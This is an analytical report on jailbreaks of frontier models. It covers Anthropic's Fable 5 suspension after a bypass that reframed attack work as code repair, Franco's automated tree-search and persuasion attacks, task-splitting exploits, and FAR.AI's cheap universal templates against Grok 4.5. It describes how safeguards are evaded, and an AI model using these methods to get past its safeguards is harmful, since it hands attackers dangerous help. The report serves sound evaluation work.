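Anthropic mainly argues that the technique gave access only to harmless work that the company had chosen to block anyway. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this blocked harmless work the safety margin. A classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic sets it to block many requests that are probably fine. Someone who wants to check their own website for weaknesses might have to use Opus 4.8 instead, but a disguised attack is less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

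It divides jailbreaks into three kinds by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a blocked request past the classifiers, but the request falls within the margin or, sometimes, is for a task that could serve either attack or defense. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces specific help that is clearly dangerous. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

Anthropic wrote on June 30 that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. This is hard to reconcile with its own system card, which quotes the UK AI Security Institute saying it obtained answers about exploiting flaws and, in some cases, several steps of a malicious operation. That sounds more like a narrow harmful jailbreak than a minor one. Anthropic may have meant only those reported after the launch.

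Whether the Amazon finding was minor depends on where the margin ends. In a detailed list published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic classified fixing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk. Most of what Moussouris described falls into those two categories. But Anthropic classified exploit development as high-risk and intends to block it, and in one case Fable 5 had written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

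Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, did not mention that code. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It disclosed the exploit on June 30 but still described the whole episode as routine defensive work. That description has some merit, because a script that checks whether a repair worked often tries to trigger the original flaw, so a defender's test can closely resemble an attacker's demonstration. Still, by Anthropic's own list, at least one output seems to have gone beyond the margin.

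Anthropic had acknowledged the margin at launch, when it wrote that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. But it did not publish the margin's boundary. Without a boundary set in advance, a developer can describe almost any mild bypass as falling inside the margin, and outsiders have no basis for disputing it.

### Whether the finding contradicted a launch claim

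The Amazon finding did not disprove the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would work on most or all cyber tasks. The known results cover only finding flaws, fixing them and, once, exploiting one. Nothing public suggests that the technique also produced ransomware or helped anyone break into a network.

Some of the government's supporters described something much worse. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened "the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. That would have contradicted Anthropic directly. But no company or agency has published evidence for this claim, Moussouris's account of the Amazon report does not support it, and Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other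 five companies may have found something else and kept it private.

The finding does undercut another of Anthropic's launch claims, that jailbreaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The Amazon researchers got past them by describing the same job differently, which takes no special skill. They asked for something milder than the serious attacks Anthropic's testers had mostly attempted, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system, so the claim could still be true of those attacks. But readers could reasonably have assumed that "extremely difficult" covered everything the classifiers blocked.

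Anthropic had already published findings that were in one respect worse than Amazon's, since the British testers and Trajectory Labs had got further with their jailbreaks. The government nonetheless acted on the Amazon report, and the best explanation that doesn't involve politics is that the technique was easy. Fewer attackers can use a jailbreak that takes specialists days to develop, but almost anyone could stumble on this one. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, the model might pose the sort of national security risk that would prompt intervention in other industries. That is a good reason to worry about easy jailbreaks in general, but it justifies this order only if the technique gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

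### Who checked the comparison with weaker models

Anthropic maintains that the bypass provided nothing new. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. It also tried eight other models on the single exploit, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was already well behind the leaders.

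Anthropic ran this comparison itself and did not give the number of attempts or the instructions that each model received. Moussouris had read the Amazon report, but her post does not describe running the code through other models. The open letter named several models that could do similar work, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, but this was based on general experience, and Moussouris wrote that her cosigners had not yet read the report. The Amazon researchers tried Mythos and Opus alongside Fable 5, so Amazon may have some of the relevant results. No outside group has published a check of Anthropic's comparison.

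Even so, the claim is probably true. Much of the test code contained publicly known flaws, which are much easier to find than new ones. Their descriptions and fixes could have been in the models' training data. Anthropic would also have taken a risk by inventing results about its competitors' models when Amazon and the government both had the report.

A bigger problem is that the comparison shows only that the flaws in the Amazon report were easy to find, not that the technique would have failed on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. If calling the job a repair got past the classifiers regardless of the code, an attacker could have submitted more difficult code and received the full benefit of the stronger model. An administration official told Axios that the government worried about this model and not others because only Mythos had reached that level of ability, so the flaws that only the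 stronger model could find mattered most.

Anthropic already had material for a test. It had asked its models to find new flaws in about 830 targets from open-source software, and Mythos 5 produced at least a crash in 80.0% of them, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Somebody could try the Amazon technique with Fable 5 on the targets where Mythos 5 succeeded and Opus 4.8 failed. If the classifiers stopped Fable 5, Anthropic would be right to call the jailbreak minor. If Fable 5 found the flaws, Anthropic's launch claim that the model gave no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 would be wrong for anyone who knew the technique. The outcome is uncertain because the classifiers can react to a dangerous answer as well as to a suspicious request.

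There is little sign that attackers benefited in practice. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but it could not determine what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of illicit distillation. That is mildly reassuring, but the report includes only a selection of the cases Anthropic detected, and the original version of Fable 5 was available for just over three days.

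### The new classifier and the government testers' view

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier during the shutdown. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for that increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms.

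Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders. The 99% figure counts against her claim that no meaningful fix was possible, but it applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report", and variations on it might still work. There are many honest ways to ask for help with faulty code, and a classifier that blocked them all would make Fable 5 a poor programming assistant.

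When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it. Anthropic had just argued that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. So for the code in the Amazon report, someone using the technique might get much the same answer as before, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request. This fallback makes sense if the purpose is to deny attackers only what weaker models can't provide. It would do little to satisfy an official who objected to an Anthropic product finding software flaws at all.

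According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the closest thing to an independent assessment, and it is awkward for the government because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. If its researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the Amazon finding had not changed their minds. But the wording is Anthropic's, it came without test results, and the company had an obvious interest in a favorable summary. The reported agreement also doesn't address whether weaker models could match the Amazon results.

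The Commerce Department never conceded that the order was a mistake. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls based on "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" is consistent with the view that the models had been too risky before the repair. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the license requirement.

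Anthropic has since narrowed its safety margin for biology. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In a later post on its biology safeguards, Anthropic reported that an updated classifier would stop many fewer harmless requests.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. On June 30, it proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had published a rival set four days earlier in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The two overlap a good deal:

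| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can other people get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | None |
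| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | None | Depth |

In a fuller draft after Fable 5's return, Anthropic kept its four criteria and turned them into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The criteria scores are added together to give a provisional level, which reviewers can raise if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but can't lower.

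If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring stops and it is rated informational, the lowest rating, however broad or easy it is. The technique in the Amazon finding was easy to use and easy to discover, so it would score high on those two criteria. But if weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero, and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would be rated informational.

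The logic is sound, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does little harm. But the rating then depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models, which only Anthropic has reported running. The score can also depend on which examples a researcher chose, because a technique tested only on easy code can look harmless even if it would help an attacker with hard code.

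Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the scale a poor measure of how well safeguards work. A developer's jailbreaks could be rated less severe because its competitors had released stronger models.

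Someone still has to do the scoring under either set of criteria. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, complains that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide on their own when to make repairs. Anthropic has opened a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. CNAS would go further and have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it and run the same tasks on other companies' models before officials decide how to respond.

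## Automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic's dispute with the government was about cyberattacks. In the same week of June 2026, Franco was using automated attacks to test Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 on a much wider range of harms, from fraud to bad medical advice. Franco later added Fable 5.1, released on September 1. The latest version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports success rates in getting harmful answers of 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Little of this contradicts what Anthropic had published. Its own tests also found Fable 5.1 somewhat worse at handling harmful requests, and its strongest claims were about cyberattacks, where both Fable models resisted nearly all of Franco's attempts.

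### Four kinds of attack

Franco drew on the same list of 7,826 harmful requests for all three models. The most elaborate of the four attacks was the tree search. The attacker wrote several versions of a request at once, a scorer rated the replies, and the attacker developed the most promising versions for up to three rounds. The rates below include only replies that at least four of the five judge models classified as harmful.

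| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | abandoned |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because Franco ran those two attacks in full against all three models. With 15,652 attempts per model, the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Fable 5 did best no matter how many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, and better when three or more were required.

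The repeated-rewriting figures are less useful because the campaign was incomplete. It covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and only 27 for Fable 5, where a bug stopped it. Franco abandoned it for Fable 5.1 because of the cost. Franco calls Fable 5's 4.70% rate a lower bound, but only the number of jailbreaks is a lower bound, since testing the other 28 subcategories could have raised or lowered the rate.

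Fixed disguises almost never worked, succeeding 17 times in 46,956 attempts on Fable 5. This fits Anthropic's report that 30 public jailbreaks got no harmful cyber help from that model. Franco attributes the tree search's greater success to adaptation. But just over half of its successes against both Fable models came in the first round, when the attacker would normally have had no reply to learn from. The persuasive rewording never adapts, yet it worked nearly as well as the tree search against Fable 5.1. Much of the advantage over fixed disguises may therefore come from having an AI model invent a pretext for each request, whether or not it learns from refusals.

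The models also failed on different subjects. With persuasion and tree search combined, Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and exploit development (21.9%). Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 did worse than the other two on misinformation, at 21.7%.

The overall rates therefore depend on the mix of requests. Judging by the published counts, about a fifth of the requests are in a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. Weighting all ten categories equally would give rates of roughly 5.6% for Opus 4.8, 2.5% for Fable 5 and 7.3% for Fable 5.1, and leave the ranking unchanged.

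### The version from June

The institute's announcement, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), is dated June 15, three days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, so the version Franco attacked almost certainly had its original safeguards.

The first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* covered two models, used three judges and required two of them to agree. It reported tree-search rates of 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. Including that version's persuasion results gives combined rates of 7.6% and 3.3%, compared with 5.76% and 2.72% in the current version. Both versions have the same number of attempts, so the new judging rules probably account for the change.

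Franco applied the new panel to all three models, so the current figures are comparable in that respect. Comparing June's 6.1% for Fable 5 with the current 8.75% for Fable 5.1 understates the difference. The latest version also still includes the claim that Opus 4.8 resisted its worst attack 89% of the time, although the new rate of 8.52% means it resisted over 91% of the time.

### When the model gave no answer

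Fable 5 often returned empty replies. These can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates using only the attempts that got an answer.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Among the tree searches that each model answered, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears. Franco reasonably concludes that the advantage was largely a matter of declining to engage, but declining still reduced the harmful help an attacker could get. The two sets of rates imply that in 1,000 tree searches, Opus 4.8 would answer about 840 and give harmful help in 85, while Fable 5 would answer about 515 and give harmful help in 50.

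The recalculated rates are more useful for judging what might happen if an attacker found a way to stop a model from leaving prompts unanswered. They are still imperfect for that purpose, because each rate covers only the prompts that one model answered. If Fable 5 left the most blatant prompts unanswered, the rest were probably better disguised and harder to resist. Nobody knows how it would have handled the prompts it didn't answer.

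A model's own refusal usually contains some text, so many of the empty replies were probably classifier blocks. Anthropic's developer instructions, *Refusals and fallback*, show that the API returns an empty reply when a classifier stops a request before Fable 5 has written anything. In June, the listed reasons for a block were cyberattacks, biology, building rival AI models and extracting the model's reasoning. Only about 9% of the requests on Franco's list are about cyber, so blocks for those reasons can't easily account for the 44% of attempts that Fable 5 left unanswered.

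A broader filter might explain the empty replies. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* already allowed for blocks outside the named categories, and a later version adds a category for other policy violations. Technical failures might also explain them. Franco's repeated-rewriting campaigns hit a routing bug and ran out of credit. If similar failures produced empty replies in the other campaigns, they made the models look safer than they were.

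Silence is also a problem if it affects legitimate users. Franco couldn't measure that effect without sending harmless requests. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of acceptable requests through the API, but it ran the tests in the harmlessness chapter without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The low refusal rate therefore doesn't rule out a production filter that blocks many harmless requests.

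### Whether Fable 5.1 is really worse

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the combined success rate tripled, and the persuasion rate rose about eighteenfold. But Franco also changed the attacker, from a version of the open Qwen3 model to a version of the newer Qwen3.8. The tree search also used a different scorer, and the judges saw only the replies the scorer had flagged.

Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped about equally with every kind of attack, yet the gap between the two Fable models was much larger for persuasion. The study mistakenly describes the tree-search gap among answered attempts as exactly zero, but its own figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. The argument is weak even with the correct figures, because a persuasion attack gets one try and its success depends on how well the attacker writes it, while a tree search can make up for weak prompts with more tries. An attacker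 that writes better might therefore improve persuasion far more than tree search.

Franco's other evidence is that tree-search success on child safety fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which was tested with a newer attacker. A stronger attacker shouldn't lower the success rate, so Fable 5.1 probably improved on that subject. This doesn't show how much of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate on other subjects came from the model rather than the newer attacker. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker could show this, but Franco acknowledges not having done so.

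Anthropic's own tests are better evidence of a decline. The Fable 5.1 card describes the model's harmlessness results as "mixed". The table shows the share of harmless replies to undisguised harmful requests.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.98% | 99.17% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

The figures for the two Fable models come from the Fable 5.1 card, and those for Opus 4.8 come from that model's earlier card. Anthropic updates these tests between cards, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. For example, Fable 5's result on claude.ai was 98.51% in its own card.

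Through the API, failures rose from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 5.33% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more willing to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as a historical exercise. Persuasion attacks exploit this weakness. Both Franco's study and Anthropic's card describe replies that refuse the request and then supply related details. Franco read some persuasion jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 that all five judges had confirmed, and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a caution or an educational framing.

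Anthropic wrote that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, while Franco considers a reply that refuses but then gives the requested information to be a jailbreak. Which view is right for a given reply depends on what its details would let someone do. Franco published no systematic human review of the replies, so outsiders can't tell how many were seriously dangerous.

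Fable 5.1 likely became easier to persuade, but an eighteenfold increase is probably a poor estimate of how much. On claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Anthropic found almost no difference between the two Fable models on undisguised requests. The change therefore matters most to businesses that use the API without adding their own safety instructions. Franco did not test whether the claude.ai prompt would also stop persuasive rewordings.

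The two sets of tests rank Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in opposite orders. Blocked prompts could explain part of the difference, because they lowered the attack success rate against Fable 5 in Franco's test, while Anthropic tested without its additional safeguards. But Fable 5 also resisted persuasion better than Opus 4.8 on the prompts it answered, so blocking doesn't explain all of the difference.

### A broad list and narrow claims

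When Anthropic claimed that its safeguards are extremely difficult to jailbreak and that it had found no critical jailbreak, it was referring to cyberattacks. Franco's results in that category support these claims. Jailbreak attempts that combined persuasion and tree search succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, but only 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1.

In tests reported in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information on 100 harmful cyber topics and 100 dual-use ones, which have both offensive and defensive uses. It got useful answers on only two topics, both dual-use. That overall rate of 1% is close to Franco's rate.

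Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and got no complete exploit from that model alone. But in four sessions, its testers got a working exploit by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Franco's attacks pursued one request at a time against one model, so they wouldn't have found this weakness.

Franco's study provides little evidence about the biological safeguards, because the list has no separate category for biological weapons. It also didn't find a universal jailbreak. Even if the whole tree search counts as one technique, it worked on less than 9% of requests, far below FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters.

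Most of Franco's successes concerned harms for which Anthropic had published no jailbreak rate, such as fraud and psychological manipulation. They are mainly unreported failures, though Anthropic had already disclosed some of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated conversations about child safety through the API, Fable 5 responded inappropriately at least once in 12% of conversations and Fable 5.1 in 16%. Franco's tree-search rates on child safety were lower, at 10.2% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Fable 5.1. The requests and grading differed, but a reader of Anthropic's cards would already have expected some failures under pressure.

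Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Each model produced hundreds of harmful answers, so this is true if an attacker will accept any of them. But it is misleading if the attacker wants a specific answer, because even the most successful attack failed on more than 90% of requests.

Franco also doesn't report how often the models answer the same requests without an attack. The models might have answered some of them anyway, especially the less serious requests for advice, so the success rates don't show how much the attacks increased compliance.

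### Which model answered a blocked request

Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway, a service that passes requests on to them. On claude.ai, blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, but Franco doesn't mention whether this also happened through the gateway. If it did, some replies counted as Fable 5's came from Opus 4.8.

Automatic fallback to Opus 4.8 was probably off during these tests. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5, the developer API has no automatic fallback by default. The results also suggest that it was off, because fallback would have replaced many of the empty replies with text. With fallback on, some of the attacks on exploit development would probably have succeeded, since 21.9% of those attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, but none succeeded against either Fable model.

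If so, Fable 5's cyber rate of 0.28% describes the API with fallback off. On claude.ai, Opus 4.8 answers requests that trigger the classifier, so the rate there could be higher, although the system prompt might also stop some attacks. An attacker gains little from this because they could choose Opus 4.8 directly, but Franco's test probably makes Fable 5 look safer on cyberattacks than a test on claude.ai would.

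Testers can check which model wrote a reply. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing software, records this when fallback is on, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. The same page says fallback works only through Anthropic's own API and not through several other cloud services. Franco could remove most of the doubt by naming the gateway and publishing the model identifier and stop reason returned with each reply.

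## Grok 4.5: a 0.73% compliance rate and a $58 jailbreak

Franco measured how often attacks on the Claude models worked on average. Someone planning to misuse a model cares more about how cheaply they can find one technique that nearly always works, and a model can resist most attacks even when such a technique is cheap to find. In July 2026, xAI reported that its new model, Grok 4.5, complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under attack. FAR.AI tested the model the same week and found dozens of universal jailbreaks, at a cost of about $58 each. Both figures may be correct, but FAR.AI's is a good reason not to call the model robust.

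### What xAI disclosed

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, with a revision six days later. In it, xAI wrote that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" under "intense adversarial pressure" and gave the 0.73% rate as evidence. It described its attacks as a broad, continuously updated set that included recent and newly observed techniques. Some were single messages and others whole conversations, and the jailbreak could be in the user's message or the system prompt. That is a wider range than xAI had used for Grok 4.1, which it tested with fixed single-turn templates.

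xAI did not disclose how many attacks or requests it used, how many tries it allowed, which kinds of harm the requests covered or how the rate varied between them. Nor did it report how often the most successful attack worked, which matters most to an attacker who can choose.

On weapons, xAI reported that Grok 4.5, with all its safeguards on, refused 97.9% of dangerous requests about biology, 96.7% about chemistry and 97.9% about radiological and nuclear material. That means it didn't refuse 2.1% to 3.3% of these requests, although xAI doesn't mention attaching jailbreaks to them. In a more general test, it complied with 1.1% of harmful requests. These rates are all higher than the 0.73% in the jailbreak test, which is odd because jailbreaks are meant to make a model comply more often. The requests in the jailbreak test may have been easier to refuse, or many of the jailbreaks may have been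 so clumsy that they made the model more likely to refuse.

Customers could use Grok 4.5 through the API and several coding and office tools, but xAI had not yet added it to its consumer apps. An outside test through the API therefore tested the product xAI was selling. xAI wrote that the model "may be augmented" with filters for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, so it is unclear which customers got them.

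The safeguards mattered because the model was capable. With them off, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the practical virology test, compared with 22.1% for human experts. It scored 80.4% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, close to Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. xAI considered Grok 4.5's biological and chemical knowledge to be below the company's danger threshold.

### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

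Timm and colleagues collected 67 simple techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They include role play, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. Few techniques like these work alone, so the team's software combined them into templates that could each hold any harmful request. More than 100 million combinations were possible. The team tested 1,000 that the software picked at random and 500 that an experienced attacker on the team put together.

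Testing every template on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team eliminated weak ones early. They first tried each template on eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a template worked on at least four of the eight in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain, and if it worked on half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. They counted a template as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72.

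| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among 500 expert templates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated above $14,000 |

These counts include every template that was universal in at least one domain. The expert's templates, which were not tailored to either model, had success rates of 77% against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random ones. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said the best techniques take little technical skill. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode about the leaderboard, he compared them to social engineering of "a rather credulous individual".

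The team also sent each model every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 360 requests, or 4%. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on one request each, and Fable 5 on none. Grok 4.5 refused nearly all of these plain requests, which broadly supports xAI's weapons figures, so the disagreement is about how it responds to jailbreaks.

xAI's card also has a cyber comparison that points the other way. On an internal test, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful and dual-use requests, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Timm and colleagues tested those two older models as well and found no universal jailbreak in either. The two results can both be right, because xAI's rate includes dual-use requests, some of which a developer might want its model to answer. A low rate on that test might mean that a model is cautious about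 ambiguous requests, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

### Where the $58 comes from

Timm and colleagues calculated the average cost of a universal jailbreak by dividing what they spent on querying a model by the number they found. The 63 jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5, at $58 each, imply that the whole random search cost about $3,700. The 18 found for Gemini, at $278 each, imply a total of about $5,000. Most of the difference in cost per jailbreak therefore comes from how common the jailbreaks were.

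An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on the same idea are not worth much more than one. The team therefore also estimated what it would cost to find the first, assuming an attacker who works through the templates in random order. This attacker tries each template on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. Survivors face a test of 103 requests, which is large enough to distinguish a template that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time, with modest error rates. The expected cost is roughly:

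price per attempt × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × templates tried before one passes × correction for near-duplicates

Here s is the average chance that a template survives the first check. If s were 10%, the attacker would need an average of 17.5 attempts per template instead of 103, so discarding bad templates early would save most of the money.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
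| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

An attacker who skipped the first check would pay much more, between $719 and $954 in Grok 4.5's four weak domains. The models ranked in the same order whichever settings the team chose.

The ranking of the domains by jailbreak cost is less certain. In FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to jailbreak, at $24 by simple division. The stricter method makes it the most expensive of the four, possibly because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, which that method discounts, or only just reached the 75% threshold.

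The team found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't calculate a cost per jailbreak directly. Instead, it estimated a limit: zero successes in n tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3 in n. At that rate, finding one jailbreak would cost about $14,200, and a lower rate would make it more expensive. The same $14,200 appears for every model and domain where the team found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so the figure depends more on the size of the search than on any one model.

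FAR.AI's statement that costs vary "more than a hundredfold" compares $58, a simple average, with a limit from the stricter method. If both figures come from the stricter method, the strong models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain. For an attacker who skips the first check, they cost at least 15 to 20 times as much. These gaps are all large, but the data are not precise enough to support "a hundredfold."

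The $58 covers only API charges for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, requests and graders, so a newcomer would pay more. The team cautions that the figure is better for comparing models than as an absolute price. An experienced attacker could pay much less. More than three quarters of the expert's templates worked on Grok 4.5, so someone with similar skill would probably succeed with their first or second template.

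### How a low average can hide a cheap jailbreak

An invented example shows how xAI's figure and FAR.AI's could both be right. Suppose 1 in 100 attack templates works on 75% of requests and the rest never work. A developer who averages the results across all the templates gets a compliance rate of 0.75%, close to xAI's 0.73%. An attacker who tries templates at random finds one that works after about 100 tries, or 800 prompts if each template is tested on eight requests, and can then get harmful answers to three out of four requests.

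Suppose instead that every template works on 0.75% of requests. The average is the same, but the attacker has nothing to reuse and needs about 133 tries for each new question. This is a large practical difference because, as Davies pointed out, the harmful projects that universal jailbreaks make possible take many exchanges with a model. A developer could also halve its average without making the model safer, by adding an equal number of useless attacks to the test.

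FAR.AI's counts allow a rough check of whether averaging alone could explain the gap. A template that reaches the threshold in one of the five domains works on at least 15% of all requests. Because 63 of the 1,000 random templates did so, average compliance across the random set must have been at least 0.9%, even if the others failed completely. That is close to 0.73%, so xAI could have got a similar figure using attacks about as weak as FAR.AI's random ones.

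The expert's templates had 385 successes out of 500, so their average must have been at least 11.6%, about 16 times what xAI reported. Averaging can't explain a gap that large. Either xAI's attacks were much weaker than the expert's, or most of its requests concerned harms that Grok 4.5 handles better than weapons and cyberattacks, or it tested with stronger safeguards than API customers got. Different reasoning settings are a common cause of such gaps, but both sides ran the model at high reasoning.

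I would call this an undercut figure rather than a conflict.

 xAI published too little about its test for anyone to show that 0.73% is wrong, but the claim that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" doesn't follow from it. Reporting the success rate of the single best attack in each domain would have shown readers the problem.

### Why biology held up

Grok 4.5 and Gemini both resisted every template in biology. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks there among the expert's templates, so xAI had evidently fixed something. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. FAR.AI's launch post is wrong about biology, since it describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested".

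Filters are probably part of the explanation. When Timm and colleagues sent plain requests, Grok 4.5's API blocked about 82% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, and Gemini's blocked 99%. Grok 4.5's API blocked 39% of the chemistry requests and none of the cyber or explosives requests, even though xAI had described cyber controls. Fable 5's API blocked every request in all five domains, which fits the many empty replies Franco got from that model. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in chemistry even though its API let through nearly all the chemistry requests, so blocking requests in advance isn't the only effective defense.

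In the Cognitive Revolution episode, Gleave gave two reasons for the emphasis on biology. First, developers started with it, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to get right. Second, it is easier to separate dangerous from ordinary work in biology than in chemistry. International treaties already name chemical weapons publicly, and the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps heavily with legitimate industry. The second reason doesn't fully excuse the chemistry results, because two other developers' models resisted the same attacks.

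### Google's response

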